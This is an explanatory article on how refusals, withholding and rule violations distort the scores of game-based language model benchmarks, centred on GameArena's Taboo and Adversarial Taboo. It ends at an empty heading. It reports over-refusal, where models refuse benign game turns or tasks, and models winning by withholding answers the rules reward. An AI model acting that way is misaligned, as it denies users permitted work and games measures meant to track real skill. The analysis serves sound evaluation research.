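# How Refusals and Rule-Breaking Distort Game-Based Tests of Language Models

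## How a game becomes a score, and where refusals enter

A game-based benchmark is a test in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, plays a game against another model, a person or a fixed program. The researchers record who won and report the result as a measure of skill. Researchers have used games to measure artificial intelligence for decades. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) traces this history from the chess computer Deep Blue through the Go program AlphaGo to Cicero, which played the negotiation game Diplomacy at human level. On the paper's own platform, hosted by the data-science site Kaggle, language models play chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles.

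A win rate measures skill only if both sides played, and language models often don't. They decline a turn, dodge the question or make a move the rules forbid, and the people running the benchmark must then decide how to score the game. That decision can affect the score more than the difference in skill between two models does.

### Why test with games at all

Most tests of language models are fixed lists of questions with known answers. These tests become less useful as models get close to full marks, because the scores no longer separate them, and as the questions leak into the training text of later models. *ZeroSumEval* (Khan, Alyahya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which most leading models already scored above 90%, so researchers moved to a harder set. The other common method is to ask people, or another model, which of two answers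 they prefer. These judges apply inconsistent standards and tend to favour the longer answer.

Games avoid much of this. They need no answer key, because the rules determine who won, and the test gets harder as the opponents improve. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) adds that rules and rewards are easy to program, while play can require long-range planning or guessing what another player is thinking. Even a simple word game like Taboo is demanding. One player describes a concept without using its name or a list of related words, and the other tries to guess it. Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues (2025), in *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation*, point out that the describer must understand the rules, know the concept well enough to paraphrase it and avoid the listed words, and that the guesser must combine several clues. In their set-up, a program called the Game Master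 explains the game to each model and passes messages between them.

A common criticism of game-based tests is that the result reveals little about how the model reached it. Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2024) argue in *GAMEBoT* that a model can reason nonsensically and still find the winning move, or play well for most of a match and lose through one mistake. They therefore report both an outcome metric, computed only from wins, losses and draws, and a process metric, based on what the model did or inferred during the game, such as whether it correctly worked out where the ball in Pong was heading. The two can differ widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.97 out of 1 on the Pong sub-questions but only 0.12 for its results, on a scale from −1 to 1, largely because it kept centring the paddle on the ball when it had been instructed to use the corner.

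### From play to a number

Every game has end states, such as a checkmate, a correct guess or a turn limit that runs out, and the rules assign a payoff to each. On the most common scale, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A model's score is its average payoff over all its games, which equals its win rate if there are no draws. Lin and colleagues use 1, 0 and −1 instead, and their scores can be converted to the common scale by adding one and halving the result. In poker, payoffs are measured in chips.

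Many benchmarks then fit ratings to the results. The Bradley-Terry model gives each player one number for strength and assumes that the chance of one player beating another depends only on the difference between their numbers. A computer searches for the numbers that make the recorded results most likely. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) uses the scale familiar from Elo ratings in chess, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64% and a 400-point lead means about 91%, counting a draw as half a win for each side.

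Ratings are calculated from the same wins and losses as win rates, so any errors in those results also affect the ratings. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, includes a formal result that average win rates and Bradley-Terry ratings put models in the same order if all models face the same tasks. In that case, a scoring rule that reverses the order of two models' win rates also reverses the order of their ratings.

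### Refusals, withholding and broken rules

In a hypothetical word game, the describer must get the guesser to name "kettle" without saying "boil", "water" or "tea". The describer offers the clue "It whistles on the stove when it is ready." A guesser that plays might reply "Kettle", or it might reply "Saucepan", which is wrong but still a guess.

A **refusal** occurs when the model declines to take its turn or answer the question, whatever its reason. For example, the guesser might reply, "I'm sorry, I can't take part in this game." **Withholding** occurs when the model keeps talking but avoids the content the game is meant to draw out. A guesser that replies, "What a lovely clue, it could be so many things in a kitchen!" is withholding because it doesn't make a guess. **Abstention** covers both. A **rule violation** is a move the rules forbid, such as the describer giving the clue "You boil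 water in it", an illegal chess move, or a reply in the wrong format.

The organisers decide what happens next. They may award the game to the other side, in which case the offender loses by **forfeit**, meaning through a rule violation or a missing move rather than the opponent's play. Or they may drop the game from the statistics because the players did not follow the rules, which makes it a **void game**.

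Models refuse for several reasons, the best known of which is safety training. Developers teach models to turn down harmful requests, and the models then refuse some harmless ones too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question with an alarming verb. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), the harmful requests used in training also contain harmless phrases, and models learn to refuse in response to those as well. Games about secrets, bluffing and murdered villagers presumably contain many phrases that look suspicious. Such phrases may not fully explain the problem; *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) says that existing remedies explain little about why models trained on correctly labelled examples still reject innocent questions.

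Sometimes a separate filter blocks a request before the model has answered. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 tasks that involved predicting how a piece of software, a text game or some other environment responds to an action. All 3,696 refusals came from four models made by Anthropic. In 99.4% of them, the stated reason was a restriction on cyberattack content, which Anthropic enforces with classifiers that also block some benign work.

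Other non-answers have nothing to do with safety. A model may misread the instructions or use up its thinking budget before answering. *ManagerBench* (2025) asked models to choose between options A and B. A version of Google's Gemini with a capped thinking budget gave neither letter 44.51% of the time, which the paper attributes to the cap. No other model exceeded 5%.

Models can also simply be too cautious. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet folded poker hands too early, even when they could have stayed in for free and the prompt told them not to. Folding is a legal move, so such a game counts as played, but in a guessing game the same caution leads to withholding. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues wrote their prompt with help from professional poker players. It states that the aim is to maximise expected winnings, because a model could otherwise reasonably decide to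 protect its bankroll.

A model may also abstain because it is good strategy. In the Taboo game of GameArena (a different benchmark from Kaggle's), a model that stays silent wins. A game's transcript seldom shows which of these causes led the model to abstain, so the definition of refusal does not include the reason.

### The basic formula

Suppose a model plays N games and refuses a share r of them. Call its average score in the games it does play s, its **conditional skill**. Call the score that the rules give for a refused game v, the **refusal value**: 1 if a refusal counts as a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss. The played games contribute (1−r)N × s points and the refused games rN × v. Dividing the sum by N gives

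score = (1−r)s + rv.

Subtracting s leaves the error, the distance between the reported score and the model's conditional skill:

error = r(v−s).

The error grows with the share of refusals (r) and with the gap between the score a refusal gets (v) and the score the model usually earns by playing (s). It is positive when refusing scores higher than playing. Since v and s both lie between 0 and 1, the error can never exceed r in size, so a few refusals barely change the score. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test on mental-health conversations, Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of 610 and scored near or below zero on them. Leaving them out raised its score to 0.631. By the formula, that is a gain of about 0.01, well within the margin of uncertainty.

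The effect is large when a model refuses often. Saban and colleagues count a refusal as a failure, so v is 0. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 41.36% of their tasks and passed 44.93% of the rest, and 0.5864 × 0.4493 gives 0.2635, the 26.35% they report. The error is more than 18 percentage points. They count refusals this way because a simulator that declines to answer is of no use to anyone trying to run it. The 26.35% is a fair measure of usefulness but a poor measure of how well the model predicts.

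A **null player** is a program with no skill, such as one that always refuses. Researchers use null players to find out what score a program can get without skill. For a player that always refuses, r is 1, so the first term vanishes and the score is v. Running one is therefore the quickest way to discover a refusal value that the designers never wrote down.

Rule violations can be added to the formula in the same way. If a further share q of games ends in a violation scored as w, the score becomes (1−r−q)s + rv + qw, and the error becomes r(v−s) + q(w−s). The two terms can cancel, so a score that looks about right may contain two large errors. The value of w can vary even within one platform. In Kaggle's Game Arena, repeated illegal moves lose a chess game outright, but in poker they only force a check or a fold, and in Werewolf repeated unreadable replies lose the turn. Lin and colleagues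 had to pick a value by hand for five models that hardly ever produced a valid move in Checkers. To compute averages, they gave each of these models −0.5, or 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1. The lowest score among the models that did play was −0.41, and a program choosing legal moves at random got −0.01.

### Two models, four rules

Model A refuses 40 of 100 games and wins 30 of the other 60. Model B plays all 100 and wins 55. Both face the same opponents, and no game they play ends in a draw. Model A's conditional skill is 0.5 and Model B's is 0.55, so B plays slightly better.

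| A refused game counts as | v | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a win | 1 | 70% | 55% | A |
| a draw | 0.5 | 50% | 55% | B |
| a loss | 0 | 30% | 55% | B |
| void | none | 50% (30 of 60) | 55% | B |

Model A ranks above Model B only under the rule that counts a refusal as a win. The two models tie when 0.3 + 0.4v equals 0.55, which gives a refusal value of 0.625. The swing looks even larger in ratings. Against a single opponent of fixed strength, the same play by Model A would put it about 147 points above that opponent if refusals count as wins and 147 points below if they count as losses, while Model B would be 35 points above in both cases.

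Refusals also change the opponents' scores. Each refusal gives the opponent 1−v for a game it didn't play, so if refusals count as losses, A's opponents share 40 wins from unplayed games.

### When a draw is neutral, and when dropping the game is

Scoring refusals as draws and dropping them gave Model A the same 50%. That is a coincidence of the numbers. With v at 0.5 the error is r(0.5−s), which is zero only when s is itself 0.5. Let Model A win 48 of its 60 games instead of 30, so that s is 0.8. Draws now bring it to 68%, twelve points too low. Let it win only 12, and draws lift it from 20% to 32%. A draw pulls every refusing model towards the middle, to the benefit of the weak ones and at the expense of the strong. (Counting refusals as losses is harsher on a strong player: the Model A that wins four games in five would score 48% and finish behind Model B.)

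Dropping refused games always gives the conditional skill, so the error by the formula above is zero, but conditional skill covers only the games the model chose to play. If the model would have scored u in the games it refused, its skill over all games is (1−r)s + ru, and a benchmark that drops refusals overstates it by r(s−u). This overstatement is zero only if u equals s, meaning that the refused games were on average as hard for the model as the rest. If Model A had refused the 40 hardest games and would have won 8 of them, its skill over all 100 would be 38%, but the void rule would still report 50%.

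Nobody can observe u, because the games never took place, but researchers can check whether refusals cluster in certain kinds of task. In GlobeBench they do. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 coding tasks but only 11 of 334 game tasks, and games were the domain where models did best overall. Claude Opus 5 refused 72.6% of the tasks that depended on something more than 40 turns back and 40.7% of the others, and every model did worse on the tasks with the longer dependency. Dropping refusals from the scores would move four Anthropic models from 3rd, 10th, 13th and 18th place to 2nd through 5th. Saban and colleagues print these higher scores but warn against comparing them with other models' scores, because each model would be scored on a different set of tasks. Win rates and ratings are guaranteed to agree when all models face the same tasks, and dropping refusals removes that guarantee.

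Refusals can also depend more on a task's wording than on its difficulty. In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) gave models logic puzzles in several formats. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles written in formal notation but accepted some of those written as prose. Content filters blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, yet it recovered nearly all the facts in the 14 puzzles it answered, several of which were among the hardest in the set. Fourteen puzzles that happened to get past a filter are a weak basis for a ranking, and Eisner treats the scores of heavily blocked models as lower bounds.

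## A Taboo game that a silent model wins: GameArena

*GameArena* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents three conversation games that people play against language models. It offers them as an alternative to fixed question lists and to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers. In the week the researchers compared, 4% of Chatbot Arena conversations yielded a usable vote, while 86.9% of GameArena sessions yielded a usable result. Between July and September 2024, the researchers collected 2,240 sessions with players they recruited online and paid 8 dollars an hour. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2. Their developers have since released much stronger models, but the scoring problem lies in the rules and would affect any model.

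In Akinator, the person thinks of an object, and the model wins if it names the object within 20 yes-or-no questions. In Bluffing, the person makes a claim about themselves, such as having been to space, and the model asks up to five questions before declaring the claim true or false. A model that never guesses always loses both games, so both have a refusal value of 0.

### How to win at Taboo

In Taboo the refusal value is 1. The system gives the human player a secret word from a fixed list, such as "eggs", and the player tries to make the model say it without using the word themselves. The player has five rounds and up to 140 characters per message. If the model says the word, it gets a chance to guess the secret word, and a correct guess wins the game. The human wins only if the model says the word within five rounds and then fails to guess it.

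The model can therefore win either by working out the word and naming it, or by getting through five rounds without saying it, which requires no reasoning.

Hu and colleagues print one session that Llama won by guessing. The player asked about islands around Australia, then about an island near New Zealand beginning with S, then about the ethnic group with the highest obesity rate. Llama's third answer mentioned Samoa. Llama was then told that the secret word was in its previous reply and asked to guess it, and it guessed Samoa.

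Mistral won another session without working out the word. The player's first clue was that the item came from a field, and Mistral asked for more context. The player added that the main ingredient grew in a field. Mistral asked whether people cooked or baked with it, and the player said yes. Mistral then invited the player to start the game. The player thought the game had started three messages earlier and spent the last two rounds trying to find out who should be asking the questions. This is withholding, since Mistral kept talking but never offered a word. It is also a rule violation, because the instructions told the model not to reply with questions, but Mistral was not penalized for it.

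GPT-4o's session contains an outright refusal. It correctly answered two questions, naming the home of the elves in *The Lord of the Rings* (Rivendell) and a Rick James song ("Super Freak"). The player then asked it to join the second halves of the two names. GPT-4o replied that it had to be careful about traps and would not combine the words. It refused two more requests, which used up the five rounds, so it won under the rules. The win rate counts this game the same as Mistral's, even though GPT-4o had the pieces of the answer and Mistral had none.

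The instructions encourage this kind of play. One of the prompts requires the model to answer each question, but nothing enforces this rule. The same prompt instructs the model to avoid any word that might lose the game and to guess only if it is very confident or has already said the word. It also warns that a wrong guess could lose. A model that is unsure of the word risks losing if it guesses but not if it holds back, so GPT-4o's refusal was a sensible response to the instructions. An older version of the game allows ties, which *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) scores as 0, halfway between a win and a loss.

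### What silence is worth

Suppose each answer has a 20% chance of containing the secret word. A model that always answers has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting through five rounds. A model that refuses a random half of the questions runs a 10% risk per round, so its chance of getting through is about 59% (0.9⁵). A model that refuses every question always gets through.

These are the chances of never saying the word. A model that does say it can still win by guessing, and its total win rate depends on how often that guess is right:

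| Questions refused | Never says the word | Wins if its guesses are never right | Wins if half are right | Wins if all are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33% | 33% | 66% | 100% |
| half | 59% | 59% | 80% | 100% |
| all | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The top row shows that better guessing raises the win rate from 33% to 100%. But even a perfect guesser does only as well as a model that refuses everything. For any weaker guesser, each extra refusal raises the expected score.

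Very different players can also get the same score. A model that answers everything and guesses right half the time wins 66% of its games. So does a model that never guesses right but refuses 60% of the questions, since its risk of losing is 8% per round and 0.92⁵ is 0.66.

A null player that returned a blank line every round would win every game. The best of the five real models won 67%.

### What the five models scored

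Hu and colleagues produced five versions of each game's instructions with a program that searches for effective prompts, and picked one version at random for each session. The win rates are averages over the five versions, and the ± figures are standard deviations across them.

| Model | Akinator | Taboo | Bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.55 ± 0.11 | 0.61 ± 0.18 | 0.67 ± 0.13 |
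| GPT-4o | 0.49 ± 0.13 | 0.67 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.51 ± 0.17 | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 0.62 ± 0.18 | 0.44 ± 0.22 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.02 ± 0.04 | 0.66 ± 0.13 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

Mistral hardly ever won at Akinator and never won at Bluffing, but in Taboo it came within a percentage point of the leader. Taboo scores across all the models range only from 0.61 to 0.67.

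The paper's text contradicts these figures for all three games. In the latest version, revised in February 2025, Hu and colleagues still write that Claude and GPT-4o outperform the other models in every game. In the figures, Claude ties with Gemini for last place in Taboo, and Gemini narrowly beats GPT-4o in both Akinator and Bluffing.

Mistral's score of zero in Bluffing is no better a measure of skill than its 0.66 in Taboo. Random guessing between true and false would be right about half the time. Mistral scored below that because, as Hu and colleagues note, it often failed to give a verdict within the limit. In Akinator, its games lasted an average of 19.99 rounds out of a possible 20, so it almost always ran out of questions. The same failure to commit to an answer ruins its scores in Bluffing and Akinator but does not hurt its score in Taboo.

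The order of the models in the Taboo column means very little. The gap between first and last place is 0.06, and four of the five standard deviations are larger. Hu and colleagues don't report how many sessions each model played, but an even split would give each model about 150 sessions per game. With that many, chance alone would often produce a 0.06 gap between two equally good models.

Noise cannot explain how Mistral caught up, though. It trails the next-weakest model by 42 points in Akinator and by 44 in Bluffing, far more than its own results vary. That gap disappears in Taboo, so the cause must be something about the game.

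### Comparing the ranking with other tests

Hu and colleagues checked their rankings against two established reasoning tests: LiveBench-Reasoning, whose makers update its questions every month, and GPQA, a fixed set of graduate-level questions. Both tests put the five models in the same order.

| Place | Taboo, by win rate | LiveBench-Reasoning and GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o | Claude |
| 2 | Mistral | GPT-4o |
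| 3 | Llama | Llama |
| 4 | Claude | Gemini |
| 5 | Gemini | Mistral |

The measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time. Five models make ten pairs, and the rankings agree on a pair if both put the same model ahead. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by ten. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings 0 on average.

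For Taboo, Hu and colleagues report a tau of −0.2 with both tests, so the rankings agree on four pairs of models and disagree on six. The Akinator and Bluffing win rates each reach 0.6, with eight agreements and two disagreements. But the order they print for Taboo gives five agreements, five disagreements and a tau of 0. A tau of −0.2 requires Gemini to rank ahead of Claude, and the two are tied at 0.61, so the published value depends on a difference too small to show in two decimal places.

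Mistral accounts for only part of the mismatch. It appears in three of the disagreeing pairs because it ranks above Claude, Llama and Gemini in Taboo. The other pairs disagree because Claude leads both reasoning tests but finishes near the bottom in Taboo.

Hu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the rules. They write that the Taboo win rate does not directly test whether a model can form hypotheses about the secret word, because a model can win by refusing to answer and so never saying the word.

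### How much refusals can explain

The rules plainly allow a model to win this way, and in the Mistral session a model did so by withholding. The paper gives no refusal counts for any model, so how often this happened is unknown. Hu and colleagues promised to release their session data, but their Hugging Face account, lmgame, listed no public datasets in a 2025 snapshot. The group's next benchmark, *lmgame-Bench*, uses six video games, such as Tetris and Super Mario Bros, so it adds no Taboo results.

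Without counts of Mistral's abstentions, its 0.66 is consistent with a wide range of skill levels. Under the basic formula, its conditional skill would be 0.51 if it abstained throughout 30% of its games, 0.32 if it did so in half of them, and zero if it did so in 66%.

A model can win by silence only if the game lasts all five rounds, and Mistral's Taboo games averaged 3.43 rounds. Since every game has at least one round, at most 61% of its games can have lasted all five, and that would require all the others to end in round one. Mistral won 66% of its games, so it must have won some by naming the word or because the player broke the rules.

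The true share was probably much lower. If 19% of the games still in progress end in each round, the average length is 3.43 rounds and about 35% of games finish without the model saying the word. Roughly half of Mistral's wins would then have come from guesses. In some of that 35%, Mistral presumably answered normally and was lucky or careful. This estimate is crude, and game length alone cannot distinguish a model that answers every question from one that refuses half of them and is twice as likely to say the word when it does answer. But the estimate makes it unlikely that Mistral got most of its wins by saying nothing.

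The chance to guess after a slip may be another reason the scores are so close. In the Samoa session, the system told Llama that the word was in its last reply, which contained only a few plausible answers. Choosing among them takes less skill than finding the word from the clues. If most slips ended this way, strong and weak models would have won about equally often even if none had refused.

### Asking the model afterwards

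Hu and colleagues address this by asking the model what it thinks the word is after the game ends, when an answer can no longer count against it. They call this retrospective analysis. They replay the conversation to the model with the same instructions and settings, pausing at each round. At each pause, they ask for a ranked list of 5 to 16 likely words, or a single word if the model is very confident.

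Hu and colleagues compute three main process metrics from the lists. The recall rate is the share of lists that contain the secret word, the first appearance is the round in which the word first makes the list, and the final rank is its position in the last list. Suppose the word is "eggs" and the game lasts three rounds. If the model lists only cereal and toast after round 1, then ranks eggs third after round 2 and first after round 3, its recall rate is two thirds, its first appearance is round 2 and its final rank is 1. They treat recall as a sign that the model can combine several clues, and the other two metrics as signs of abductive reasoning, which means finding the most likely explanation for incomplete evidence.

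The ranking derived from these lists is Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini, Llama, Mistral. It agrees with LiveBench-Reasoning and GPQA on every pair of models except Gemini and Llama, nine out of ten, so tau rises from −0.2 to 0.8. The same procedure changes little in the other two games, where tau goes from 0.6 to 0.8 in Akinator and stays at 0.6 in Bluffing. The large improvement occurs only in Taboo, the one game where a silent model wins, as one would expect if the win rate was the problem.

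The individual metrics are less impressive. The last row of this table gives the tau between each metric's ranking and the two reasoning tests, calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Recall rate | First appearance (round) | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.85% | 1.56 | 1.48 |
| GPT-4o | 55.78% | 2.47 | 3.83 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55.57% | 2.55 | 2.44 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71.22% | 1.98 | 4.04 |
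| Mistral Large 2 | 66.30% | 2.05 | 4.89 |
| *Tau* | *0.2* | *0.4* | *0.6* |

None of them reaches 0.8, and Hu and colleagues do not explain how they combined them. Averaging each model's places on first appearance and final rank would put Llama second, with GPT-4o and Gemini tied behind it, which gives a tau of 0.7. The published order is also the same as the one they give for Akinator. The lists agree with the reasoning tests better than the win rates do, but how much better depends on how the measures are combined.

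With five models, even a tau of 0.8 is modest evidence. Five models can finish in 120 different orders, and five of those orders have a tau of 0.8 or higher with any given ranking, so the probability of a match this close by chance is about 4%. Hu and colleagues report 0.6% because their formula treats the ten pairs of models as independent, but if Claude is ahead of Llama and Llama is ahead of Mistral, Claude must be ahead of Mistral. The tau of −0.2 for the win rates is even weaker evidence, since 49 of the 120 orders, or 41%, give a value that low or lower.

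The lists also give some reason to doubt that Mistral won without understanding the game. Its recall rate in Taboo was 66%, about ten points above GPT-4o's and Gemini's, although it placed the word lower in its final lists than any other model did. In Akinator its recall rate was only 6%. Hu and colleagues noticed a similar contrast for Llama and suggest that Taboo is easier because the model only has to respond, while in Akinator it has to ask good questions. The same may be true of Mistral, in which case some of its 0.66 reflects real inference.

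### Whether the lists show what guided play

Hu and colleagues describe the lists as drawn from the model's hidden thoughts during the game, but there may have been no such thoughts to recover. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (*LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, 2026) point out that a standard chat interface gives the model only the visible conversation at each turn and discards any private reasoning from earlier turns.

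Baldelli and colleagues studied games in which the model holds the secret. In Hangman, a model that has supposedly chosen a word has nowhere to store it. If the letters revealed so far fit two words, and the player guesses a letter that occurs in only one of them, the right reply depends on which word the model chose. But the visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the model has no basis for replying differently. To test this, they stopped games partway and copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word, and in the others they asked whether it was some other word that fitted equally well. Ordinary chat models could not keep to a single answer, whatever their size. Giving the model a private notepad that carried over between turns fixed the problem.

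*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for 17 models playing a number-guessing game. The models were supposed to have a number in mind, but they tended to answer no whichever number the tester named. When they did say yes, it was more often for seven than for any other number.

In GameArena the human holds the secret, so the model has nothing to remember and can work out its best guess afresh from the conversation each time. This makes the lists a reasonable test of what a model can infer from the clues, which is the skill the win rate doesn't measure. But they are poor evidence of why the model replied as it did. If GPT-4o could list the right word after the game, that would not prove it had worked out the word before refusing to say it. Lin and colleagues test reasoning during play more directly by asking for intermediate answers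 during the game and checking them against answers computed from the rules.

In the Samoa session, the model's lists differed sharply from its play. Llama named Samoa in its third answer and again in its winning guess. Yet the list for that round contains "Samoan" and "Samoan Islander" but not "Samoa", and the two earlier lists contain none of these terms. If the scoring required an exact match, all three lists would count as misses, even though Llama won by naming the word. Hu and colleagues do not explain how strictly they matched words.

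Refusals can also affect the lists, because the model's replies shape the clues it receives. After a refusal, a player may give a more obvious hint, as GPT-4o's opponent did by offering a rhyme, and that makes the next list easier to get right. Mistral's confused opponent stopped giving clues. The replay keeps the original conversation, so two models may get clues of very different quality even if the secret word is the same.

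Some of the process metrics also reward abstention. In the retrospective analysis after each round of Bluffing, the player chooses one of five verdicts, running from "True" through "Unknown" to "False". The final rank is the number of steps between the last verdict and the truth, so lower is better. A null player that always chose "Unknown" would average 2.00, better than GPT-4o's 2.06 and Llama's 2.57. It would also get a perfect score on the hopping penalty, which measures how much the verdict changes between rounds. It would score zero on recall, however, because it would never pick the correct verdict. Mistral's recall in Bluffing was also zero, but its average final rank of 1.53 was second only to Claude's.

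## The same game with draws, forced guesses and a relevance check: Adversarial Taboo

GameArena's Taboo gives the win to a model that never says the secret word, but Adversarial Taboo, an earlier version of the game, doesn't. *Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (Yao, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) introduced it five years before GameArena, and the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published the paper in 2021. The attacker, like GameArena's human player, knows a target word and tries to make the defender say it.

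Yao and colleagues made the game adversarial because ordinary Taboo has a shortcut. A player can get a partner to say "memory" just by asking "Long short-term what?", since long short-term memory is a well-known type of neural network. Against an opponent, such an obvious question gives the word away, so the attacker has to lead the conversation towards the word without revealing it.

### Three rules against silence

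The two players take turns, up to ten each in the experiments. The attacker wins if the defender says the word or a variant of it, such as "bananas" for "banana". The defender may guess the word once, at any point, and wins if the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, the game continues.

Three further rules affect a defender that says nothing useful. A judge program checks whether each sentence is fluent and relevant to the conversation. A defender that hasn't guessed by the last turn must guess then. If that final guess is wrong, the game is a draw.

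The draw removes the automatic win that GameArena would give. The forced guess gives a silent defender a chance to show what it has worked out, much as GameArena's researchers did by questioning the model afterwards. But neither rule makes silence costly. Suppose a defender says nothing for ten turns and then guesses correctly with probability p. If a draw counts as half a win, its expected score is

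p + 0.5(1−p) = 0.5 + 0.5p.

The silent defender scores above 0.5 only by naming the word, so its score partly reflects skill. A blind guess among the 567 words in one of the experiments would add less than 0.001. But a silent defender can never lose, because it never says the word. If it guesses right 60% of the time, it scores 0.8. A defender that talks and loses 30% of its games by saying the word scores at most 0.7, even if it guesses right in all the others. Talking raises the score only if it draws out much better clues or if the judge penalizes silence.

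### How the judge decides

Yao and colleagues built the judge from two language models. To check fluency, they used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, which they trained further on Reddit conversations. It calculates a sentence's perplexity, which is low if each word is easy to predict from the ones before it. A sentence passes if its perplexity is below 35.

To check relevance, the researchers trained Google's BERT to tell real replies from random ones. The positive examples paired a Reddit post with a real reply to it, and the negative examples paired a post with a sentence from elsewhere. Stock replies are more common in conversation than informative ones, so the researchers removed many stock replies from the positive examples to keep the model from favouring generic answers. BERT scores each reply between 0 and 1, and those above 0.4 pass.

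The paper's appendix calls failing replies "invalid" or "irrelevant" but doesn't specify what happens to a player who gives one. The refusal value depends on that rule, because a defender that always refuses scores 0 if a failing reply loses the game but draws if it has no consequence.

It is also unclear how many abstentions the judge would catch. "I'm sorry, I can't take part in this game" would probably pass the fluency test because it is ordinary English. The relevance test might reject it, because the researchers thinned out the stock replies. But the negative examples were random sentences, so the model mainly learned to tell on-topic replies from off-topic ones. A defender that withholds information while staying on topic would probably pass, as Mistral did in GameArena when it asked whether people cooked or baked with the secret item.

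One of the printed games suggests that the standard for fluency was low. The target word was "comedy", and the defender lost after the judge allowed its reply, "This has the mentality that comedy movies invented."

Yao and colleagues list developing a more robust judge among the problems for future research. They write that conversation is too varied for a small set of rules to define what counts as an acceptable reply.

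### Draws between chatbots that weren't trying

The experiments show how often a defender can survive without any skill. In one set, Yao and colleagues used the chatbots DialoGPT, which is based on GPT-2, and ConceptFlow, which follows links between related concepts. The researchers ran five games for each of the 567 target words.

They first let two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, with no strategy on either side. The only connection to the target word was the opening message, a Reddit post that a real person had answered using that word. Games between copies of ConceptFlow ended in a draw 93.8% of the time, and games between copies of DialoGPT 95.6%. The paper lists no defender wins for these games, so the forced guess apparently played no part in them.

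These defenders are close to null players. They reply to every message but cannot detect or avoid the target word. Under a rule that gives surviving defenders the win, as GameArena's does, they would win about 94% and 96% of their games.

Yao and colleagues then gave the attacker three strategies for choosing its messages. The first was to pick posts to which real people had replied with the target word. The second used a classifier to predict which posts would elicit the word, and the third trained this classifier on the defender's own replies. Even against these attacks, chatbots with no defence drew between 49% and 84% of their games.

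Finally, the researchers let the defenders guess the word when their internal scores for it were high enough. Against the attacker trained on the defender's own replies, the results were:

| Defender | Names the word | Draw | Says the word and loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptFlow | 14.6% | 47.2% | 38.2% |
| DialoGPT | 0.7% | 84.3% | 15.0% |

ConceptFlow named the word about twenty times as often as DialoGPT, but it comes out ahead only if draws count for little or nothing. DialoGPT leads by 85% to 62% if draws count as wins, and by 43% to 38% if they count as half a win.

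Yao and colleagues explain DialoGPT's frequent draws by its more varied training sources and replies, which made it hard for an attacker that had learned from a limited sample of replies to predict the next one. The draws didn't come from DialoGPT detecting the attack. The two models' draw rates were closer under the other two attacks. With draws counted as half a win, ConceptFlow tied with DialoGPT under one of those attacks and beat it under the other.

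A defender can play actively and still draw. In a game with the target word "mile", a human defender answered each message in detail, discussing car engines, emissions rules and road chemicals. The defender guessed "vehicle", which was wrong, and the game ended in a draw. In the statistics, this game would look the same as one where the defender said nothing.

### A defender that holds back its best answer

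The other set of experiments used a simpler version of the game, in which the attacker asks questions and the defender looks up the answers in Wikipedia. Yao and colleagues tested two programs for finding answers, DocQA and one based on BERT, and improved the attacker and defender in turn.

A defender with no strategy lost more than 99% of its games to direct questions about the target word. A defender that used its guess whenever it was confident of an answer won 55% to 60%. The attacker then began asking about related concepts instead of the word itself, and the defender's win rate fell to about 26%. Draws made up 3.1% of games for DocQA and 3.4% for BERT.

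In response, the researchers had the defender withhold the answer it considered most likely and give its second-best answer if that was relevant enough. The defender saved the top answers from each turn as evidence for its one guess. Draws rose to 15.8% for DocQA and 11.0% for BERT. This is a mild form of withholding, because the defender still gives a relevant answer.

How much the change helped depends on what a draw is worth. These are DocQA's scores as a defender:

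| A draw counts as | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a win | 29.2% | 44.3% | 15.1 |
| half a win | 27.7% | 36.4% | 8.7 |
| nothing | 26.1% | 28.5% | 2.4 |

The defender became much better at avoiding the word but only slightly better at guessing it. The BERT version shows the same pattern, with gains of 11.9, 8.1 and 4.3 points. The DocQA defender's improvement would look six times as large on a benchmark that reported only survival as on one that counted correct guesses.

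The draw rates in the two sets of experiments aren't directly comparable, partly because the target words differ. For the Wikipedia version, Yao and colleagues chose common words for concrete things. The words in the chatbot games only had to be common, and the researchers found that it was harder to get a chatbot to say abstract words. A list with more abstract words would tend to produce more draws, even with the same players.

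### SPAG removes the judge

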